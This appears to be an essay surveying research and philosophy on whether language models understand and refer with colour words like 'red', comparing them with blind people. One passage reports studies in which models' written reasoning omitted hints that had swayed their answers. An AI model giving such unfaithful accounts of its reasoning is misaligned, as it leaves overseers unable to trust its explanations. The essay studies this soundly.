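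We could have the same trouble with "red". Suppose we tell a pupil that "red" applies to anything the colour of a ripe tomato. The pupil gets fire engines and post boxes right, but then calls a glossy green pepper red because they took "colour" to include shine. We can add that shine doesn't count, but then the pupil has to apply "shine" correctly. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do from case to case. He compared a rule to a signpost, which directs people only because they have a custom of following signposts.

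Neither argument shows that rules are useless. A learner of French may well run through a rule about hair before saying "roux". But a rule helps only someone who can already apply it, so competence must involve more than stating rules, in a person or a model. A model with a flawless definition of "red" still has to apply it, and a second definition wouldn't remove that need. A model's definition therefore doesn't prove that it can use the word, but sceptics can't fault a model for using "red" without consulting a definition, because people usually do the same.

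The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers know the rules of grammar tacitly, as part of a system in the mind that they use but can't report. For example, English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", though few could state the rule about the order of adjectives. Ryle's regress doesn't refute this view, as long as the system works in accordance with the rules and the speaker doesn't have to consult them, just as a pocket calculator can carry a digit without consulting a rule.

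The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a different objection, that behaviour can fit a rule that doesn't guide it. Two different sets of rules can also fit the same behaviour, so behaviour alone doesn't show which set the speaker follows. With a model, researchers can at least look for an answer by changing the internal state that supposedly encodes a rule, as Lasri and colleagues did when they erased the encoding of singular and plural.

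### Asking a model and measuring it

Chomsky also distinguished competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they do with it when they are tired or distracted. Linguists have to infer speakers' competence from behaviour, but with many language models they can read the probability the model assigns to a word without asking it a question.

To find out whether a model prefers "red" to "crimson" after "The theatre ended its season in the", we can give it those words and calculate

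direct preference = ln P("red") − ln P("crimson")

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.001, the preference is 6.4. We can also ask the model which of the two words is more likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of its possible answers. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would favour the same word either way.

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared measuring a model's probabilities with asking it questions. They tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, first singly and then in pairs. They asked each question in three ways. Measuring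 probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. So a model that answers questions about "red" badly may still have learned how to use the word.

Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities could count as its competence and its answers as its performance. They also discuss the linguist Roni Katzir, who opposes this distinction. He argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because, unlike a person, it can't use extra time to correct a slip. This argument no longer fits many current models, which write out pages of reasoning before they answer and often correct themselves as they go.

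The demands of answering a question can also hide what a smaller model knows, as Hu and Frank argued in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. On grammar, models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when the researchers measured probabilities, but larger ones did better when the researchers asked them questions. Hu and Levy's ranking of the two methods therefore depends partly on model size, and the leading models of 2026 are probably much better at answering questions about usage.

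Even so, the two methods often disagreed about individual sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. The researchers also checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of a near twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They did not. The answers seem to come from general knowledge about English, which the twin shares, rather than from the model inspecting its own predictions. This is a null result for open models, and the researchers accept that larger commercial ones might differ.

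### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A model may also be better at defining a word than at using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) first explains why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few questions can rule out all the misunderstandings. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong.

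"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages, if it agrees with f* on a keystone set but not everywhere.

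"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, could use concepts they had defined correctly. The models first defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. They then had to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, write new examples and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

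The paper reports failure rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, but the researchers doubled that rate so that pure guessing would score 1, which gives the 0.55. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical forum post, halves all three figures, but the paper describes doubling only for tasks where a guess has an even chance of being right.

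The post's main objection is better. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and the researchers didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. This is a serious omission because their argument depends on people not failing in this way. The post's writer still doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time. The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as a definition. Later performance improved only modestly, so memorised definitions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

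In a second experiment, a model had to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reason in writing before they answer, did so about 2% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models at editing examples, so a model can be consistent and still misapply a concept.

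*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this second experiment to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 when judging single examples they had produced themselves, but 0.60 for lists of examples. Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that it had all these attributes.

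A model that never counted scarlet as a kind of red would be perfectly consistent but wrong. In the study's medical tests, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified. Within a single model, though, consistency didn't predict which concepts would cause mistakes. The study didn't repeat the comparison of definitions with use, so we don't know how much of the 2025 gap remains in newer models.

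*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the Potemkin results alongside other uneven performances, such as the sharp drop in models' accuracy on base 9 arithmetic. It concludes that models have a real understanding in use, but one tied to the statistics of their training data. If so, "red" should be an easy case, because the training data contains far more ordinary uses of "red" than definitions of it. That is probably less true of "Pareto optimality", one of the 32 concepts. With "red", a model is more likely to resemble a fluent speaker, who uses the word well but may struggle to define it, than a dictionary.

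### A stated rule for calling things red

One experiment tested the third sense of "explicit" on colour words, although with models that process images. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) coloured between 0% and 100% of each of a set of line drawings of objects and shapes. They asked five models how much of an object must be a given colour, such as red, for the object to count as that colour, and then asked what colour the object in the picture was. They asked 173 people the same questions.

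The models often broke their own rules. GPT-5-mini did so in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a familiar colour, such as apples. In one case, it set the threshold for red at 50%, described the apple as mostly white, and still called it red. GPT-5-mini's estimates of the amount of colour were close to the true percentages, so misjudging the amount can't explain this. All five models followed their rules less well for familiar objects than for plain shapes. The gap was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 25 and 32 for the others. Apparently, what the models had learned about familiar objects interfered with how they applied their rules.

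Nemitz and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that people, by contrast, follow their rules. People who stated a threshold before seeing the pictures gave 60% on average, but began calling things coloured at about 33%. For those who stated it afterwards, the figures were 52% and 26%. In the middle of the range, people followed their stated thresholds only about 30% of the time. This rises to over 80% only if we replace the stated thresholds with ones fitted to people's answers, which shows that they answered consistently but not that they followed the rule they stated.

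The paper attributes the difference to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a scene a colour covers. But the overestimate it cites is 10% to 20%, which is too small to turn 33 into 60. A simpler explanation is that people who use "red" well are still bad at saying when they use it. Stating the rule may still have influenced them, since those who stated it first were a little stricter afterwards. People also treated apples and plain shapes alike, which the models did not.

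### Does an explanation report what happened?

People also give unreliable accounts of their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. A false explanation of a word choice therefore wouldn't show that a model can't use the word.

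A true explanation doesn't show much either, because someone who had only read the sentence could often give the same one. If asked why it wrote "red" and not "crimson" about the theatre's finances, a model will say that "in the red" is a fixed phrase, which any reader could have said. The model could in principle draw on more than the text, because attention gives it access to its earlier hidden states while it writes the explanation. To show that it does, researchers need evidence of privileged access, meaning a source of information about oneself that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which you can recognize in yourself without having to watch yourself go looking for food.

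*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model introspects only if its way of getting information about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use that takes no more computation. The researchers asked models to report their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The models could appear to do this, but they tended to report a low temperature whenever the prompt had asked for a "factual" sentence. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well.

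Explanations are most useful when the cause of a choice isn't obvious from the sentence. A mention of Mars early in a conversation might lead a model to call a sunset red instead of orange, and its explanation might not mention Mars. Researchers have looked for similar omissions by planting hints in test questions. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer. An earlier study put the figure at 61%, but it used less explicit hints and a stricter standard for acknowledgement.

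In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts. However, the models had no such advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them, which the sunset case requires.

Training can apparently give a model some ability to describe its own behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to state whether its answer would change if they removed a cue, such as a hint. The explanations it was trained on described its behaviour before this training. They also trained it to keep behaving much as before, but its behaviour drifted slightly. When the cue was a hint and the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases, even though the training examples described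 the old.

They then copied hidden states from one question into another, one position and layer at a time. Changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the training that held its behaviour steady, the correlation was 0.53. This is good evidence that the answer and the explanation depend on some of the same internal states. But the model had special training and answered one narrow kind of question, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot's spontaneous account of why it wrote "red" is accurate.

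Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard: to introspect, a model must represent its states as its own states, as well as being affected by them. In earlier work, Claude models had sometimes detected when a researcher added a concept to their hidden states. Singh and colleagues gave four open models a similar task, but on some trials used only the prompt to push the model towards the concept. The models often wrongly reported this as tampering with their states, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. The lower standard seems enough for explanations of word choice, because we want to know whether the explanation depends on what produced the word. It can do so even if the model doesn't represent itself as choosing.

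### A test on "red"

These experiments suggest a four-part test using a single word. In the first part, the model defines "red" in several of its uses. This is the easiest part to pass by recall, so it should count for little by itself.

The next test uses borderline cases, such as whether a brick or hair the colour of a new penny is red. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks models to name colours in one word and forbids answers like "red-orange", which is a useful way to force a decision. Borderline cases often have no right answer, so testers should compare the model with the spread of people's answers. If 60% of people call the hair red, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 is closer to ordinary usage than one that gives it 0.99. Testers should also measure the probability of "red" in ordinary sentences about such hair, in case the model uses the word normally but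 has trouble with the direct question.

The model then writes new sentences under constraints that make copying unlikely, such as using "red" to describe both a debt and a dress in one sentence. People judge these sentences, and the model also judges them in a separate conversation.

Finally, the model explains what is wrong with "The firm is redder than its rival", said of two firms' debts. The test should also include some correct sentences, to catch a model that always finds a fault. The model might explain that "red" has no comparative. This rule would also exclude "Her face is redder than the curtains", so if the model accepts that sentence, the rule doesn't guide its use of "red".

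| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Good definition, poor judgments and sentences | The model can repeat descriptions of the word but not apply them |
| Poor definition, good judgments and sentences | It can use the word without being able to describe its use, like many speakers |
| Sensible probabilities, poor answers to questions | It has trouble with the questions, not with the word |
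| Orderly judgments that differ from people's | It uses "red" consistently, but not as English speakers do |
| Good results throughout, but judgments that break its stated rule | It can both use and describe the word, but the description doesn't guide the use |
| Good results throughout, and its use changes as its explanation predicts | The explanation identifies something that affects the use |

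We could test for the last result by having the model write "red" after "After heavy losses, the theatre ended its season in the". We would then ask whether it would still write "red" without the first three words, and remove them to check its answer. We should also ask a second model to predict the outcome from the text alone. If it predicts just as well, the first model's explanations may be accurate, but they give us no reason to think it has inside knowledge of how it chose the word.

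## Colour words without sight: blind people and text-trained models

The English philosopher John Locke thought that words alone could never teach anyone what a colour is. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he told of a studious blind man who had long puzzled over the names of visible things and one day said that he understood "scarlet", and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, describe another of Locke's examples, in which a blind person learns to call marigolds yellow but thinks that "yellow" describes how they feel. On this view, a blind person can learn facts about colours without understanding what they are about. Sceptics say much the same about language models, so people born blind are a useful comparison.

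By the age of four, a blind child called Kelli understood more about colour than Locke's blind man. The American psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described her in *Language and Experience* (1985). Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025) that Kelli knew that colour is a property of physical objects and that people perceive it only with their eyes. A child who took "yellow" for a texture would expect to feel it. Kim and colleagues add that young blind children know that thoughts have no colour and that someone can look without seeing.

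### Bananas, stop signs and an imaginary island

In a 2021 study, Judy Kim and colleagues questioned 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted people about 54 kinds of object. These included natural objects, like lemons, artefacts whose colour serves a function, like stop signs, and artefacts that could be almost any colour, like cars. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that only half of the blind participants named yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. Blind people also agreed with each other less about objects' colours than sighted people did, and the gap was about as large for things like stop signs as for the other objects.

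The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Both groups thought that two lemons or two stop signs would probably match and that two cars probably wouldn't. As a control, they also rated how likely two people were to use the object for the same purpose, and gave high ratings to cars and low ones to natural objects such as leaves. So they weren't simply rating natural objects as more uniform in every way.

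In the next experiment, blind and sighted participants imagined exploring a remote island where they found green "Enly" gems, which the islanders used for power, and yellow "Kanpas", which sprayed odourless chemicals in the home. They rated how likely the next gem or sprayer was to have the same colour. The objects were invented, so nobody could have heard them described before. Both groups again expected natural objects, and artefacts whose colour mattered to their function, to match in colour more often than other artefacts. Blind people had been slightly less sure than sighted people that real natural objects would match, but this difference disappeared with the invented ones.

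The two groups also gave similar explanations. About half of each said that objects like stop signs have their colours by convention, and about a quarter said the colours make them easier to see. Even a wrong answer could have a sensible reason. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions a blind participant who said polar bears are black, because black would absorb heat and keep them warm. Someone who thought "black" meant a texture, or a sound like a trumpet's, could not have given that reason.

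The study found nearly the reverse of what Locke expected, which was that blind people would know the facts about colour but not understand it. Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, argues in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about which things have which colours.

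### Why blind people miss facts that models know

In a 2019 study, Kim and colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture and colour, then describe the groups. Blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour. The correlation between their sortings was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. One might expect colour to be the easiest of the three to learn from other people, because English has common words for colours and fewer for shapes and textures, and the sighted participants did find colour the easiest to put into words. They put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos. The blind participants' colour sortings showed no such clusters and partly followed how closely the animals are related.

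The researchers concluded that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, instead of remembering descriptions. This works well for shape but badly for colour. Anyone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has wings, but not that it is pink, because most birds aren't.

Descriptions may still matter despite this result. People may rarely mention a colour even when it is easy to name, as with yellow bananas. Hauptman and colleagues note that most blind people do know that school buses are yellow, which they can only have learned by being told. Americans often say "yellow school bus", so this is what we would expect if blind people learn the colours that others mention.

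Language models are much better than blind people at naming the typical colours of objects. The largest text-only models in the tests of reporting bias usually picked the typical colour, and Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 even answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. A model is trained on so much text that it can learn facts people seldom state, whereas a person has to fill the gaps by reasoning. A model that gives the right colour for a banana may therefore understand less about colour than a blind person who gets it wrong.

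### Redder mugs and heavy colours

People born blind also know a good deal about how colours are related. Bedny and Kim, in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, asked 20 blind and 15 sighted adults to rate how natural it sounds to call one object redder than another. Both groups found this most natural for two red mugs, less so for a red mug and a purple one, and least for a red mug and a blue one. Someone who had only memorised which things are red would have no reason to treat purple and blue differently. But colour similarity affected the sighted group's ratings more, so blind people may have a less precise idea of how similar two colours are, or may give similarity less weight.

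The second possibility has some support. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which blind people gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging how similar two things were, even when they knew the colours. This is similar to the finding that some language models' hidden states contained information that the models didn't use for a particular answer. But blind people have an obvious reason to ignore colour, since it doesn't help them find the lemons in a fruit bowl.

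Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people did, though less strongly. People rarely say outright that red is heavy, so how could blind people have learned this from language?

*Learning about color from language* suggests a way. Liu and colleagues used the links between colours and adjectives in word embeddings to predict the associations that blind and sighted people report. Their method projects each colour onto a line between opposite adjectives. In its simplest form, if c, h and k are the embeddings of a colour, "hot" and "cold", the colour's position on the line is

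position = c · (h − k) / |h − k|

where |h − k| is the distance between "hot" and "cold". A colour with a higher value lies further towards "hot". These positions predicted the associations that both blind and sighted people reported.

The embeddings learned the associations mostly from indirect co-occurrence, through words like "embers" that appear with both "red" and "hot". Embeddings trained on fiction gave the best predictions, better even than GPT-4's, perhaps because novelists write more than other writers do about how things look and feel. People could also identify some of the words most informative about a colour's associations. These results show that the information is available in language, but not that blind people learn it by tracking co-occurrence as an embedding model does.

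### How many colours does a fairy tale book have?

Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. The artefacts came in 30 pairs of roughly the same shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help one object serve its purpose but would be useless or distracting for the other. Forty of the sighted adults served as a reference group for the rest.

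Blind and sighted people both estimated that objects like the fairy tale book had more colours. Twenty other sighted people rated how much having many colours would help each object do its job, and these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the sighted group's estimates and 0.82 with the blind group's. One sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person said that colours attract children's attention.

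GPT-4 also gave more colours to objects for which colour was useful. The table shows how well the groups' estimates agreed. The second column gives the average correlation between individuals and the reference group or GPT-4. The last column compares group averages for the difference between the two objects in each pair, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Comparison | Single objects | Differences within pairs |
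|---|---|---|
| Sighted people and the sighted reference group | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people and GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people and GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 (not significant) |

On the differences within pairs, GPT-4 agreed with blind people but not reliably with sighted ones. The researchers report no test of whether the two correlations differ, so the results don't establish that GPT-4 is closer to blind people because both learned about colour from language. With only 30 pairs, the true correlation behind the 0.23 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. The researchers instead argue that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways, because blind people agreed with sighted people and GPT-4 did not.

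Their explanation is that blind people work out the answers from an intuitive theory of why makers use colour, whereas GPT-4 may rely more on its huge memory. Some of GPT-4's answers were strange. Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was 4.75 standard deviations above its average, while blind people put the tape only half a standard deviation above theirs and sighted people put it below. But the blind participants could have used memory too. Someone who has often heard children's books described as colourful would give the same estimate as someone who reasoned about why publishers print them that way. The imaginary island is better evidence of reasoning, because the objects there were new.

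GPT-4's explanations don't establish how it reached its answers. It justified its estimate for the instruction manual by referring to "most I've seen", probably because sighted people wrote most of its training text.

### Had GPT-4 learned from pictures?

Hauptman and colleagues call the version of GPT-4 they used, gpt-4-0613, text-only and say that it was trained exclusively on text. But Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, conclude from the available information that GPT-4 learned from both text and images. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* also classes it as a language-vision model. The disagreement may arise because "text-only" can describe either the data a model was trained on or the input it accepts from users.

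The comparison with blind people depends on whether GPT-4 learned only from text. If it also learned from pictures of fairy tale books, it is more like a sighted person answering questions over the telephone. This doesn't affect blind people's answers, so the study's conclusion about them still stands. The results from simple word embeddings also stand, because those certainly learned only from text.

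### Burgundy meetings and the opposite of maths

In *Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), a study of colour metaphors, Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues studied whether people and models associate colours with words that have no standard colour. According to Stanford University's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), more than 500 men with normal vision and more than 150 colour-blind men chose from 12 colours the ones that best and least matched words such as "shame", "sociology" and "three", and made-up words such as "gricker". The researchers also put each question more than 100 times to GPT-3.5, which learned only from text.

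For a given word, about 20% to 40% of the people in each group chose the same colour, compared with the 8% expected by chance. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but its choices often differed from people's. Like people, it most often matched maths with blue, but it matched "gricker" with green, while people most often chose grey. Colour-blind men's choices were closer to those of men with normal vision than to GPT-3.5's.

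In the AIhub interview *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Douglas Guilbeault argues that colour-blind people would resemble the model more if they relied only on the statistics of language. He thinks they also draw on emotions, sounds and the colours they do see. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* explains that people with red-green colour blindness, the most common kind, confuse colours such as red and brown but probably still see bluish and yellowish ones. They have therefore seen many colours, so their answers can't show what language alone teaches in the way that a blind person's can. Made-up words can also carry linguistic clues, since one that looks like "blood" may suggest red to a person or a model.

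The researchers also asked which colour is the opposite of maths. People most often chose pink, while GPT-3.5 chose purple. Guilbeault told Stanford University that people do well at this because they understand what an opposite colour is. But the visual opposite of blue is yellow or orange, depending on the colour system. People may have been thinking of stereotypes about boys, girls and mathematics, which a model could learn from text. If so, GPT-3.5 missed a cultural association rather than something that can only be learned by seeing.

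*Can ChatGPT actually "see" red?* (McNulty, 2025) reports that ChatGPT could explain "it was a very pink party" by linking pink with happiness, but did worse with the unfamiliar metaphor "the meeting made him burgundy". A sighted reader can picture a face turning dark red with anger or embarrassment. Painters interpreted new metaphors better than the other groups and referred more often to the experience of colour. The researchers take this as evidence that working with colour enriches the meaning of colour words. That may be true, but painters also read and talk about colour more than most people, so their advantage could partly come from language.

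GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and its failures don't show that later models will fail, let alone that text is insufficient. Nadler is too quick to say that a model should master colour metaphors if the answer is purely statistical, because a corpus could contain everything needed to interpret "burgundy" without a particular model having learned it.

### Ratings of sight, taste and movement

Xu and colleagues went beyond colour words and studied 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Some questions, such as how exciting a word is, had little to do with the senses. Others asked how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, or through movements of a part of the body. The models at first generated replies saying that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked instead how much human beings experience each thing.

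They then checked whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's ratings did. On seven questions unrelated to specific senses or movements, they found no evidence of this in 16 of the 28 comparisons across four models. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons on the senses, all 4 involving GPT-4, and 2 of the 20 on movement. Text therefore seems to convey what people feel about a flower better than how they smell or handle it.

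The study also compared GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, which learned only from text, with GPT-4 and Gemini, which also learned from images. The newer models tended to improve most on questions whose answers are closely tied to vision in human ratings. The strength of that tie explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Xu and colleagues conclude that training on images was a major factor in the improvement.

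Other results in the paper make this less certain. GPT-4 also caught up on taste. The gap between how well the model agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other fell from 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4. Pictures can hardly explain that, and Marjieh and colleagues also doubted that they explained GPT-4's better similarity ratings for colours. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore account for much of the improvement.

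Some of the remaining gap may also come from how the models use the rating scales. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes a study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their other ratings. Such ratings are only loosely relevant to "red", because a model that knows, as Kelli did, that colours are visual can give "red" the highest score for vision without knowing anything about how red looks.

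### What Mary learns

Could anyone learn how red looks without seeing it? The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson invented a case to isolate this question in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour and colour vision, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they see a ripe tomato and call it red. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time. Jackson argued:

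1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. When she leaves, she learns something about seeing red, namely what it is like.
3. Therefore, some facts about seeing red are not physical facts.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities, not information. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it, much as someone who has read everything about cycling gains an ability when they first ride a bicycle. But people seem to know what it is like to see an exact shade while they look at it, even though few could pick it out from its nearest neighbours a minute later. Earl Conee proposed instead that Mary becomes acquainted with the experience, as someone who has read all about a city becomes acquainted with it by visiting, and that this acquaintance is neither an ability nor knowledge of a new fact.

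Brian Loar accepted that Mary learns something, but he argued that she gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, not a new fact about the world. Similarly, someone who knows that Cicero was an orator can learn that Tully was one without realising that both names refer to the same man. Daniel Dennett rejected the second premise. He argued that if Mary's captors tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would notice at once, because she would know exactly how blue and yellow things affect her brain. He thought we find this hard to believe only because we can't imagine knowing every physical fact. Jackson later gave up his conclusion.

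The dispute is about whether the mind is physical, but Mary's case is also relevant to the word "red". She could use the word perfectly before she left the room. She would know the colours of bananas and polar bears, where red lies on the colour wheel, and why people say "in the red". She would already have the knowledge that blind people in Kim's studies lacked, so whatever she gains on leaving is something else. Sight normally gives people both a quick way to learn the colours of objects and an experience of what those colours look like. Enough language can replace the first, but according to every reply except Dennett's, the second requires more than learning facts from books.

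Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision researcher born without any colour vision, came close to Mary's position in real life. He wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour did not help him understand what colours are really like. His testimony is what most of Mary's commentators would predict, but it can't settle the argument, since he didn't know every physical fact.

### Where the comparison with blind people fails

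Defenders of text-only models often point to blind people. Xu and colleagues mention the suggestion that language could act as a substitute body for a model, as it supposedly does for blind people learning about colour. Blind people can reason well about red without seeing it, but they have learned from much more than text, so their example doesn't prove that text is enough.

Hauptman and colleagues point out that colour has no counterpart in sound or touch, but blind people can feel or smell many of the things that go with it. On a sunny day, a blind person can feel that a black car is hotter than a white one, which gives the explanation about polar bears some basis in experience. Someone who can tell a ripe tomato by its smell and softness already knows the change people describe when they say it has turned red. Hearing also lets blind people perceive things at a distance, so they have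 some idea of what sight does for others.

Blind people also share the purposes that colours serve. They buy clothes, avoid traffic and want other people to notice warnings. The participant who said that colours attract children's attention knew from childhood what it is like to have something catch your attention. When blind people explain why stop signs have a standard colour, they can therefore draw on their own experience of wanting things, whereas a text-only model has only descriptions of wanting.

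A blind person can also learn about colour from other people. They can ask which of two shirts is red, put it on, and find out from a friend that it clashes with the trousers. If they don't understand the answer, they can ask again. These exchanges may also help make their word "red" refer to the colour. During pretraining, a model can't ask questions, and its only correction is the token that came next.

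Finally, models need far more language than blind people do. Xu and colleagues estimate that the text used to train models such as GPT-3 is equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading. A blind child needs only a few years of conversation to work out that colour is something people see. This is a reason to doubt that models and blind people learn in similar ways, even when they give similar answers, but it doesn't show that what models learn is worse.

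The comparison still rules out the common objection that a model can't understand "red" because it has no eyes. The same would have to be true of people born blind, and the evidence is against that. A stronger objection is that a text-only model has no senses at all, which no human case can test directly. Even Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before she was two, learned the word "water" from a teacher who spelled it into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other.

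## Whether a model's "red" refers to red

Reference is the relation between a word and what it picks out. "Peano" refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and "red" refers to the colour that ripe tomatoes and fire engines share. Without reference, a sentence can't be true or false about anything. If "red" referred to nothing when a chatbot printed it, "Polar bears are red" would not be a mistake about polar bears.

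*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, some ants happen to form a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's, but the ants haven't said anything about anybody. When a model prints the sentence, is its output more like Luke's message or the ants' trail?

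A word can refer to one thing while the person using it refers to another. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a dog that is really a wolfhound. Her word refers to deerhounds, but she is referring to the wolfhound. A model's printed "red" could therefore refer to a colour, as the word on a shop sign does, even if the model itself refers to nothing. Most of the debate concerns the printed word, and whether any of the model's hidden states are about colour is a separate question.

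### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Hungarian looks up "piros" in a Hungarian dictionary. The definition may mention "vér", and the entry for "vér" is also in Hungarian. They could keep looking up words forever without finding out that "piros" means red and "vér" means blood, because the dictionary defines symbols only with other symbols.

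The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020. In their story, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of the people. It manages small talk, but when the other person asks for help using some sticks to fight off a bear, the octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are and can only send something that resembles earlier messages.

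We can set out the sceptical argument in five steps:

1. A text-only model learns only from strings of symbols.
2. The way symbols are arranged does not determine what they refer to.
3. Someone's words refer only if that person has some further connection to the things in question, such as seeing them, handling them or knowing enough to pick them out.
4. A text-only model has no such connection.
5. Therefore, its words do not refer.

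As Mandelkern and Linzen note, Bender and Koller drew the slightly different conclusion that a system can't learn meanings from form alone. They did not directly consider whether such a system could still produce meaningful sentences.

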